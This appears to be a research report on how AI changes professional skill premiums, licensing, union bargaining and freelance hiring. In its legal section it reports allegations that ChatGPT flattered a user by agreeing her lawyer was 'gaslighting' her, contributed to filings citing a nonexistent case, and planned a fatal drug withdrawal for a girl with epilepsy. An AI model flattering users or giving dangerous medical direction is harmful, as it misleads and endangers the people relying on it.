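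The nurses seem to have made up for missing knowledge by gathering more information. They asked for 11 per cent more specialist consultations and ordered more scans and X-rays. They prescribed fewer opioids, which are dangerous to give by mistake, and more antibiotics, which can be dangerous to withhold, yet more of their patients came back with infections. Among nurses and doctors who had each seen about 108 more cases of the same condition, the difference in length of visit was roughly half as large, but the difference in preventable stays did not shrink.

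Chan and Chen estimate that replacing doctors with nurse practitioners would raise costs overall, even though nurse practitioners earn less. If nurse practitioners treated a quarter of all emergency cases, medical spending would rise by $197 million a year, although the plausible range runs from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. Lower salaries would reduce the net cost to $129 million if one nurse practitioner could replace one doctor. Giving nurse practitioners only the simplest quarter of cases would reduce it to $29 million. Campaigns over scope of practice have used these figures. O'Reilly's article for the American Medical Association, *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, presents the $129 million as money that nurse practitioners had already cost, but it is an estimate for a hypothetical policy. The Emergency Nurses Association objected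 to the study's methods, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*.

Neither side says much about how widely individuals differ, which is Chan and Chen's most awkward finding. A doctor one standard deviation costlier than the average doctor adds 21 per cent to the cost of a case, about three times the average gap between the professions. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner is less costly than a randomly chosen doctor 38 per cent of the time. Within each profession, the better performers didn't earn more. A medical degree is therefore a useful but rough guide to the care a patient will get.

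### Why the two studies disagree

Check-ups are easier than emergencies, but that seems to explain only part of the difference. Nurse practitioners added 7 per cent to the cost of fairly simple emergency cases and 12 per cent to that of the most complex, which fits the idea that difficulty matters. But preventable hospital stays rose among the simpler cases and not clearly among the most complex, probably because nurses treated complex patients more intensively. A less trained person may be most likely to miss something without realising it when the work is simple.

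The studies also compare different things. Chan and Chen estimate what happens when a nurse sees a patient whom a doctor would otherwise have seen. When a state changes its law, by contrast, each clinic still decides who sees whom, and it has good reason to keep the hard cases for its doctors. Some nurses may have continued to treat the same patients, but without a supervisor's signature.

Harm from a child's check-up is rare and hard to find in insurance claims. Detecting one extra hospital stay per 400 emergency visits took data on more than a million visits, so the lack of evidence of harm in Kleiner and colleagues' study is reassuring but doesn't prove safety. Less trained workers can probably do routine expert work more cheaply with little loss of quality, but the loss grows when employers use them in place of experts for all kinds of work. Neither group of nurses had a machine that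 supplied a doctor's knowledge. Such a tool might narrow the gap if it caught problems its user didn't know to look for.

### Ratings instead of exams

Ride-hailing apps let people with little training work as drivers but recorded what they did. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, used phone data to compare ordinary Uber drivers with taxi drivers who took passengers through the same app, and found that the ordinary Uber drivers drove better.

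The evidence on detours is similar. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2021) compared New York taxi and Uber trips between the same places at the same times. Taxis drove 8 per cent further than Ubers on metered airport routes. They took no such detours on airport trips with a flat fare, so the drivers were taking longer routes to raise the fare, not because they didn't know the way. An app that records the route protects passengers who are new to the city better than a driver's expertise does, because a driver who knows the streets well can also use that knowledge to lengthen the trip.

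Studies of traffic deaths conflict. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2023) found that fatal accidents rose by about 3 per cent after ride-hailing reached American cities. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) used Uber's own figures on where people took rides and estimated that ride-hailing reduced total traffic deaths by 4 per cent. The second study's data are better, since the date Uber arrived in a city is a poor measure of how much people used it. But neither result isolates the effect of new drivers' skill, because ride-hailing also puts more cars on the road and keeps drunk people from driving.

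### More bad songs and more good ones

In music, books and film, a fall in average quality may not matter much. Joel Waldfogel argues in *Digital Renaissance* (2018) that cheap recording, filming and publishing led to many more poor works but also more good ones. The number of new music releases roughly tripled between 2000 and 2008. Record companies and publishers used to choose what to release, but they were bad at predicting what people would like, so they rejected some works that would have been popular.

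Suppose 100 albums used to come out each year and 5 were excellent. If 300 now come out and 9 are excellent, the average album is worse but listeners have more excellent ones to choose from. Listeners benefit because they can abandon a bad song within a minute, and because critics and other listeners pick out most of the good albums for them. An emergency patient can't try several clinicians first, so patients don't benefit in the same way. The listeners' gain also doesn't help musicians, who now compete with three times as many albums.

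### When everyone can write a good application

Employers also need to sort applicants, and have long done so partly by how well they write. A carefully tailored application shows that the applicant read the advertisement and understood the job. It signals ability because it takes effort, and that effort is more worthwhile for someone who can do the work. AI removes the effort, so applicants of every ability can send equally polished applications.

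Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this on Freelancer.com, a website where programmers bid for small jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs, each worth $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score the applications from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each addressed the particular job, and marked down those that workers had copied from their own earlier applications.

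Before ChatGPT, an application one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was equivalent to a cut of $14.85. This understates the change, because tailoring scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. By the same estimates, one extra point was worth about $9 before and $3 after. Before ChatGPT, workers spent less than a minute and a half on the average application, but those who spent longer wrote better-tailored ones and were more likely to finish the job well. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones took less time and no longer predicted good work.

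The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Galdin says in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 within a few minutes. Employers therefore had more applications to sort through just as they became less able to sort them.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of hiring to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average pay fell by 5 per cent. The real effect by 2024 was probably smaller, because employers in the actual market could still learn something about workers' ability from their written applications.

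In this simulation, employers end up with weaker hires, though no individual's work gets worse. Employers valued a programmer at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. Suppose the abler one bids $150 for a job and the other bids $90. An employer who can tell them apart will pay the extra $60. If employers can't, the abler programmer must cut the bid or lose the job, and so, like the careful bookkeepers, loses the pay that depends on buyers recognising skill. Abler workers on the site also tended to need more money to take a job, perhaps because they had better alternatives, so many could not match the low bids. Employers came out about even, since lower pay made up for the weaker hires.

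### When AI makes experts easier to spot

AI does not have to blur the difference between experts and everyone else. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of an application or a business pitch as:

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

If AI gave everyone the same boost, employers who knew about it could subtract it and learn as much from applications as before. Employers lose information when the boost varies from person to person in ways they can't see, especially if it helps non-experts as much as experts. If experts gain far more than non-experts, their applications stand out more clearly than they did without AI.

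Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Some writers applied for jobs in data science and management consulting, and others pitched new businesses in education and retail. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they had not, first unaided and then with the option to rewrite the text using ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience in the field knew which versions had involved ChatGPT, and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

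ChatGPT raised the prose from the level of a final-year high-school student to that of a final-year college student, but evaluators rated the pitches only about 4 per cent higher. They allowed for ChatGPT's help, giving writers on average a 45 per cent chance of being experts with or without it. But they got slightly worse at telling which writers were experts. Cowgill and colleagues put the rise in screening errors at 4 to 9 per cent, using logarithms. Without logarithms, the average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, so the evaluators had little accuracy to lose.

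When writers came from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate. It helped experts from these countries more than non-experts, perhaps because experts can tell the program what to say even when their own English is weak. Siddiq and Zhang also cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which software that helped people write their résumés increased hiring. Clearer writing may have made the applicants' ability easier to see.

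The damage looks greater on Freelancer.com than in Cowgill and colleagues' study, possibly because the settings differ. The study's writers were paid volunteers with no job at stake, so their unaided pitches may have shown less of the extra effort that distinguishes a keen and able applicant. Real applicants on Freelancer.com had been making that effort, and employers had been rewarding it.

Skilled people who can prove their ability some other way should lose less. That may be hard, because ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated, and clients on Upwork have been giving credentials less weight. Employers can run their own checks. Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators were willing to pay an average of $39.37 for a check when the writer had used ChatGPT, compared with $37.27 when the writer had not.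 A skilled newcomer with no record needs an employer who is willing to pay for such a check.

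## How do professional bodies and unions respond, and does it protect pay?

When their members' skill becomes less scarce, professional bodies often turn first to licensing law, because it keeps out anyone who hasn't passed the state's check on ability. Licensing also saves customers from having to check ability themselves. Professional bodies that can't exclude newcomers may admit them on negotiated terms, or try to change what counts as proper work and who gets credit for it.

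### How much a licence raises pay

Kleiner and Krueger (2008), in *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing*, compared American workers who needed a licence with similar workers who didn't, and estimated that a licence adds about 15 per cent to pay. Union membership adds about as much but, unlike licensing, also narrows pay gaps. Their later paper, *Analyzing the extent and influence of occupational licensing on the labor market*, found that 29 per cent of employees had a licence, and that licensing was associated with about 18 per cent higher pay. Government certification, which grants an official title but lets people without it do the same work, had a much smaller effect. This suggests that much of the gain from licensing comes from keeping others out.

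Such comparisons can mislead, because people who get licences may differ from those who don't in ways that surveys miss. Brookings' *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers* puts the premium at only 5 to 8 per cent in newer data, and says even this may overstate or understate how much the barrier itself raises pay. Some of the premium may reflect useful training. The Cato Institute's *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing* also does not settle whether licensed workers gain from restricted supply or from a reputation that customers value.

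*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) has a stronger design, since it studies occupations that some states license and others don't. It finds that licensing raises wages and hours but reduces employment. Workers get back only $60 in higher wages for every $100 a licence costs them, including forgone earnings. Customers value the change in quality at $80 for every $100 that licensing adds to prices. Both groups lose on average, and workers bear 70 per cent of the loss.

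Incumbents can still gain a lot from licensing, even when a licence isn't worth its cost to the average person who has to get one. They have already paid for their licence, and states that introduce a new one often exempt people already in the trade.

The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out that these results are of little use for judging medicine and law, because every state licenses those professions, leaving no unlicensed state for comparison. The results also measure what a licence is worth against competition from other people, not from software.

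### Teeth whitening and Quicken Family Lawyer

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people who weren't dentists were charging less for it. Dentists complained to the state's dental board. Most of the complaints objected to the low prices and few mentioned harm to customers, according to the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the board's eight seats, and most of the members who served during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening.

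State law did not define teeth whitening as dentistry, and the board could sue unlicensed people but had no power to order them to stop. Instead of suing, from 2006 it sent at least 47 official letters telling whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, many with a warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls, suggesting that they evict whitening kiosks. After these letters, the non-dentists stopped offering whitening.

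The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought a case in 2010 and found a good deal of evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by practitioners is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. This means an official who doesn't work in the trade must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto them. *Supreme Court says 'open wide' to North Carolina teeth-whitening business* (Doyle, 2015) notes that the ruling did not itself strike down the state's whitening rules. A state that wants to keep competitors out can still do so openly. The letters almost certainly protected dentists' whitening fees for several years, but the board could not keep sending them on its own authority.

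Lawyers in Texas won a court case over Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that provided wills, contracts and other forms with instructions for filling them in. The state's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, which had six lawyers and three lay members according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, argued that selling the program amounted to practising law. In January 1999 a federal judge agreed, and then banned the program from sale in Texas. A Texas court had ruled the same way in 1992 about a printed guide to writing a will.

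The legislature changed the definition of practising law to exclude software that states clearly and conspicuously that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and the Fifth Circuit lifted the ban in June (*Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology*, 1999). According to the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), supporters of the bill said that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help legal products, while complaints about licensed lawyers were common. Opponents warned that programs with video "cyber lawyers" were starting to give opinions on a user's own case, and that a customer harmed by bad software could not turn to the State Bar for help. Nobody testified against the bill in committee, and the State Bar's witness took neither side.

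The opponents' description fits a chatbot much better than it fitted the software of 1999. Quicken Family Lawyer offered standard documents, whereas a customer can give a language model her letters and get advice on what to do next.

### Is a chatbot practising law?

An American court is now considering that question. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and that a year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She allegedly asked ChatGPT whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it agreed. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026,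 when Kalish (2026) described it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

Two Illinois laws might apply. One, from the nineteenth century, forbids unlicensed people to practise law. The other, from 1917, forbids corporations to sell legal services. It seems a closer fit for a company with a chatbot, but Nippon Life did not rely on it. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that widens access to justice, and that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon Life answers that it is suing OpenAI, which built and trained the tool.

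Kalish thinks a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But people may always represent themselves, and this exception matters a great deal for lawyers' pay. Two studies that Kalish cites flagged AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people without a lawyer. Some of those people would never have hired a lawyer, but others, like Dela Torre, had one and dismissed him. A ruling against OpenAI might make chatbots more cautious, but it would not stop people from drafting their own papers.

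The plaintiff is a company that had to respond to dozens of filings, which presumably made more work for its lawyers, rather than a bar association worried about fees. In a California case, parents whose daughter had epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine when it planned how she should come off the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. People who say that AI harmed them may end up enforcing licensing laws more vigorously than the professions do.

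### Therapy, and chatbots that pose as professionals

Legislatures have so far gone furthest in restricting AI in mental health care. The law firm Dechert lists laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee. The Illinois law, passed in 2025, bars AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions, but licensed therapists may use it for paperwork and other support. This protects therapists from competition by AI, but people can still talk about their troubles with a chatbot that isn't presented as therapy, so the law may save therapists little paid work.

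New York has considered a broader bill that would bar a company from letting its chatbot give any "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if it came from a person (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). The bill covered medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work, among other professions, and would let users sue for the harm they suffered, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the company. Texas, by contrast, decided in 1999 that a clear disclaimer was enough to make software legal.

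State senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, presents it as a measure against impersonation. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), she argues that people should be able to seek damages when a chatbot claims to be a doctor or lawyer and its advice harms them. A ban on pretending to be a doctor would do little to protect doctors' incomes, since a chatbot could give the same advice without the false title. A ban on substantive advice would protect much more of their work, but it would also take free advice away from people who can't afford a professional.

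The bill has not become law. It advanced in March 2026, but on 5 June it went to the Senate Rules Committee, where LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) still lists it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that on the same day lawmakers gave final approval to a narrower bill, which limits what chatbots may discuss with children about mental health, and sent it to the governor. Narrow rules for vulnerable users seem to pass more easily than broad protections for professional work.

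### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah, by contrast, waived its licensing rules and in January 2026 let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions such as diabetes. The program takes the patient's history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). Federal law also restricts prescribing, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, as *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports.

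In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for a halt to the trial and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. The state refused a day later. News From The States reported that a clinician still had to approve every renewal at that stage and that officials knew of no serious safety incident, although outside testers had found ways a user might manipulate the system. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, asked the board to press for physician oversight.

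The trial grew anyway. In October, Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, not just renewals, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors must still review every acne case (WBAP, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*). By 9 October, four companies had pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

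Automating prescription renewals should leave doctors as scarce as before, because renewals are, in Autor and Thompson's terms, an inexpert task for a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes them as administrative work that slows clinics down. First prescriptions are closer to the core of the job because they require deciding what a new patient has and which drug to try, though acne is a mild condition to start with.

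### Letting newcomers in on terms

A union that can't keep newcomers out may still be able to set conditions, as the British engineering unions did in the First World War. They had kept skilled workers scarce through long apprenticeships and strict rules about who could operate which machine. By early 1915 the army was short of shells, and there weren't enough craftsmen to make them. Employers wanted "dilution", which meant dividing skilled jobs into simple steps and giving most of the steps to women and less-skilled men, often on automatic machines that a craftsman set up.

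In March 1915 British union leaders agreed with David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, to let less skilled workers do skilled jobs until the war ended. Employers would record every rule they set aside and pay newcomers at least the customary rate for the job. The largest craft union held out for a few days until the government also promised to limit employers' profits. The Munitions of War Act gave the agreement legal force that summer.

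The government kept its main promise with the Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act of 1919, which required employers to bring back the old rules and keep them for a year. The number of women in the metal trades had risen from about 170,000 to almost 600,000 during the war, and most of those in skilled men's jobs had to give them back to the craftsmen.

Their pay advantage was less well protected. Newcomers on piece rates sometimes earned more than the hourly-paid toolmakers who set up their machines. This caused so much anger that in 1917 the government gave skilled men on hourly rates a bonus of 12.5 per cent. Knowles and Robertson (1951), in *Differences Between the Wages of Skilled and Unskilled Workers, 1880–1950*, put a labourer's rate in engineering at just under 60 per cent of a craftsman's in 1914 and nearly 80 per cent in 1920. Dilution can't explain all of this change, because pay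 gaps also narrowed in building, where there was far less dilution. Wartime pay rises of the same number of shillings for everyone had raised the lowest wages by the largest percentage. After the slump of 1921, employers locked the engineers out for weeks and won a dispute over control of the workshop.

The unions got such good terms because the government urgently needed their cooperation and everyone expected the emergency to end. Unions bargaining over AI cannot promise their members a similar end date.

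### AI clauses in Hollywood

The 2023 American screenwriters' contract, which ended a strike of almost five months, also allows the use of AI under certain conditions. AI doesn't count as a writer, and text it generates doesn't count as source material. This prevents a studio from having software produce a poor first draft and then hiring a writer at the lower rate for a rewrite. The writer instead gets the pay and credit of someone who started from nothing. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they provide was generated by it.

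The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a different kind of protection the same year. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica. If it uses the replica in place of the actor in the film they were hired for, it must pay them for the days they would have worked. The replica therefore costs roughly as much as the actor would have, which removes most of the reason to use it. This rule covers only copies of real actors. To use a wholly synthetic performer, a studio only has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

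A clause of this kind can protect the pay for a job, but it can't make a studio hire anyone. The Writers Guild counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, while writers' minimum rates kept rising. The strikes and cuts to streaming budgets explain most of the fall in jobs, and AI probably explains very little.

Contracts also expire, the writers' on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June, so both unions had to bargain over AI again after only three years, when the studios had far better tools. Before the 2026 round, SAG-AFTRA discussed asking for a fee whenever a studio used a synthetic performer, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. The fee would extend the logic of the replica clause to performers who don't exist. It would protect members' work if it were high enough to leave studios no reason to prefer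 synthetic performers, but a low fee would just raise some money for members while their work disappeared.

### Changing what counts as the work

Translators in most countries have neither a licence nor a union contract, and they have responded by setting standards. ISO 17100, the main international standard for translation services, excludes post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's first draft. A separate 2017 standard, ISO 18587, covers post-editing and requires much the same qualifications, such as a translation degree or five years' professional experience.

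The two standards state that correcting machine translation takes a trained translator and that the result is a different product from a human translation. Both points are reasonable, since someone who can't translate will miss mistakes that read fluently. But the standards are voluntary and don't set a price, so a client who thinks a rough correction is good enough can hire someone cheaper or no one. Translators who accept that post-editing is a separate service also make it easier for agencies to pay a separate, lower rate for it.

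In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm the subject when they treat famous problems as a benchmark. If universities and funders agree, the most valuable part of a mathematician's job becomes explaining results and choosing questions, work that AI has taken over less.

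The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, addresses credit by reserving authorship for humans. But OpenAI credits papers to the company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, so the firms that produce some of the most striking proofs have not accepted the rule.

Credit protects income only where pay depends on it. It does for Hollywood screenwriters, who receive further payments for credited work when a film is shown again, under a contract that binds the studios. Mathematicians are paid for the posts they hold, not for each theorem. They win those posts partly on their publications, but a declaration can't control how many posts universities fund. The mathematicians may still have good reasons to care about authorship, including that a human author can answer for a mistake.

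### Protecting the public or protecting pay?

Professional bodies nearly always defend their rules as protection for the public, and sometimes they are right. Early licensing of midwives saved lives, and emergency patients did slightly worse with nurse practitioners than with doctors. In Utah, Public Citizen, a consumer organisation with no fees to protect, wrote in support of the medical board's call to suspend the trial. Testers also found weaknesses in the system, which gives doctors a better argument than dentists had about teeth whitening.

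The whitening case looks much more like self-interest, because the complaints were about prices and the investigators sold the same service. The Texas committee's motive is harder to judge, because although no customers had complained, defects in a will are usually discovered only after the person who signed it has died.

Motives are a poor test of these rules. Justice Kennedy observed in the dental-board ruling that ethical standards can blend with a wish to limit competition in ways that practitioners themselves find hard to see. A doctor may sincerely worry about patients and also benefit if the state acts on that worry. Better tests are whether anyone has shown harm and whether a narrower rule would prevent it. For example, requiring a doctor to review an AI system's first few thousand renewals would test its safety, but still requiring a review of every renewal after a long record of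 safe use would be hard to justify except as a way to keep doctors paid.

The comparison should also be with what people would otherwise get. Someone who can afford a good lawyer may be worse off using a chatbot, but banning the chatbot leaves someone who can't afford a lawyer with nothing. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates suggest that, in occupations that some states license and others don't, licensing already costs customers somewhat more than the added quality is worth to them. Those estimates are a poor guide to emergency medicine, where bad advice can kill.

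### Why a licence may protect only the signature

The law can reserve a title, such as "doctor", or a final act, such as signing a prescription. It rarely says how much work the licence holder must do before signing. If AI does most of the preparation, the profession can keep its legal monopoly and still lose most of its paid hours:

hours of licensed work = number of cases × hours the licence holder spends on each

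Suppose 100 licensed professionals handle 50,000 cases a year, spend three hours on each and charge $100 an hour. They work 150,000 hours and earn $15 million in total. Then AI starts preparing the cases, and a professional needs half an hour to check and sign each one. If the AI is free and competition makes the professionals pass on the saving, the price of a case falls from $300 to $50. Even if the number of cases then triples, their total hours fall to 75,000 and their income to $7.5 million. This happens although no one has joined the profession and a licensed professional still signs every case. The number of cases would have to rise sixfold to keep all 100 fully employed.

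In the formulas for easier entry and automation, a licence holds the rise in supply, s, at zero but does not affect d, the change in how much labour buyers want. A profession that uses the law to stop easier entry can therefore still be hurt by direct automation.

Hourly pay may hold up better than total income. In Autor and Thompson's model, people stay scarce as long as a machine can't do the hardest task in the job, and a legal duty to sign works like a hard task that no machine may take. If demand is elastic, the remaining licence holders could even earn more per hour. But when there is work for only 50 of the 100, they will compete for it, and competition law forbids them to protect their income by agreeing to keep charging $300. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to exempt a lawyers' minimum fee schedule that the Virginia State Bar had helped to enforce, and it later relied on that case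 when it ruled against the dentists.

The Utah acne service may show where this leads. Each $4.99 monthly subscription brings in about $60 a year. Unless the company makes money elsewhere or is willing to lose it, that $60 has to cover the doctor's reviews and all other costs. The company decides how many minutes of a doctor's time each patient gets, although the doctor keeps the title and the signature.

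Much of the London cabbies' trade has moved to phone bookings, which their licence doesn't reserve for them. Self-service also moves work outside lawyers' protection, because the law stops an unlicensed friend from drafting someone's claim but lets people draft their own with a chatbot.

A rule that set a minimum time for each case, or a maximum number of cases for each professional, could protect professionals' hours as well as the requirement that they sign off on the work. It would also keep prices high, and patients and clients would easily see what it cost them, so professional bodies may find it harder to win than a rule about who signs.

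### Workers without protection

If 29 per cent of American employees need a licence, about 70 per cent do not, and they lack even the protection of a required signature. Programmers, copywriters, illustrators and translators can all face competition from newcomers who need no licence. Kleiner and Krueger also found that more educated workers and union members are more likely than others to need a licence, so licensing and union protection tend to go to the same people.

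Freelancers have the fewest options. American labour law gives employees a right to bargain collectively but treats independent contractors as businesses, and businesses that agree on prices break competition law. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the International Association of Conference Interpreters to stop setting fees for its members' work in the United States. Screenwriters can bargain collectively for an AI clause because the law regards them as employees of the studios, but playwrights, who do much the same work, can't because they own their plays and license them to theatres.

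Workers without a licence or a union have to persuade the legislature directly, and the record of such appeals is discouraging. In 1808, when their pay had already fallen a long way and the power loom was still rare, handloom weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage, and the House of Commons refused.

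## Does AI even out skill, and do clients then pay less for it?

Clients hire freelance writers, programmers and translators one job at a time, so if AI is making these freelancers' skills less scarce, the effect should appear early in their market. For it to appear, AI has to bring less skilled freelancers' work close to the standard of skilled freelancers' work, and clients have to stop paying extra for skill.

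### Who gains most from AI

The first experiments after ChatGPT's release suggested that AI evens out skill. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave short writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. Those given ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time and wrote about 18 per cent better. The weakest writers benefited most, though some analyses found similar gains in quality at every skill level. In a study published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer service agents at a software company. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, an AI assistant made novice and low-skilled agents 34 per cent more productive and hardly helped the most experienced. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but only slightly and inconsistently better. Where it improved quality, the weakest students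 gained most.

Wiles and Horton (2024) point out that researchers devised the tasks in most of the laboratory studies, and that the AI could often do them with little or no help. If two people hand in what ChatGPT wrote, they will get similar marks even if their skills differ greatly. We can't tell from such an experiment whether the tool made a weak writer good or made the writer unnecessary.

AI helped strong performers more when the task was open-ended. Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their results. Those whose businesses were already doing well gained 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, and those who were struggling did 8 to 10 per cent worse. Otis and colleagues suggest in the later version that the two groups got similar advice but acted on different parts of it.

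A 2026 trial with patent lawyers, led by David Autor with researchers at Google, also tested what people could do after they lost access to the AI. It began with 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, and 91 completed all three months. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, they drafted sections of patents and criticised existing drafts, and two raters who did not know who had used AI scored each piece. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that AI improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, and that junior lawyers gained most.

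The lawyers then reviewed a draft without AI. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that those who had used AI for three months did 0.32 standard deviations better than those who had not, and that senior lawyers gained 0.45. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors did no better on average, with more strong scores and more weak ones. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

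The finding about juniors is uncertain because only 24 of them took the unaided test, and 7 of those were in the group without AI. These figures come from a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), which also reports that Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool. A simple comparison of 17 people with 7 would have a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, as large as the seniors' gain. Juniors may therefore have learned as much as seniors without the trial detecting it.

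Both tests matter for pay. A client who buys a finished draft cares about the quality of work done with AI, where the juniors closed part of the gap, but a firm that needs somebody to catch the AI's mistakes cares more about unaided judgement.

### Why similar output need not mean similar pay

Suppose a weaker writer produces 10 articles a week and a stronger one produces 16 of the same quality, and clients pay $100 for each. AI raises the weaker writer's output to 18 and the stronger writer's to 20. If these two are typical of the market and nobody joins or leaves it, the number of articles rises by 46 per cent, and the price has to fall until clients buy them all. The table shows weekly earnings.

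| | Price per article | Weaker writer | Stronger writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| With AI, demand elasticity of 2 | $83 | $1,489 | $1,654 |
| With AI, demand elasticity of 1 | $68 | $1,232 | $1,368 |
| With AI, demand elasticity of 0.5 | $47 | $843 | $936 |

The stronger writer's pay lead shrinks from 60 per cent to 11 per cent at every elasticity of demand, but average pay may rise, stay the same or fall depending on that elasticity. When demand is inelastic, the weaker writer earns less than before, despite having gained most from the tool. Newcomers would push the price down further.

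Actual pay gaps may not follow output this closely. Experiments give everyone the same task, but in most workplaces senior and junior people do different ones. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* gives the example of a law firm where a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner manages clients and plans legal strategy. AI can do more of the associate's usual work than of the partner's. The associate may write a much better memo with AI and still fall behind in pay, because the firm needs fewer associates to write memos.

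Clients also have to know that the skill gap has narrowed. Until they do, they may keep paying for a good reputation out of habit or caution. Checking whether they have stopped requires market data.

### What gets freelancers hired on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang looked for signs of commoditisation on Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for short contracts. They collected 201,857 profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a type of work. Between January 2021 and March 2026, these people won 2.26 million contracts. The analysis had four steps:

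1. Siddiq and Zhang turned the text of each profile into embeddings, as Autor and Thompson did with task descriptions, and sorted the information into self-presentation (such as job title and skills), credentials (such as education and past jobs), reputation (such as ratings and feedback) and price.
2. For each quarter, they fitted a model that predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win from these four kinds of information. They tested it only on freelancers whose data they had not used to fit it.
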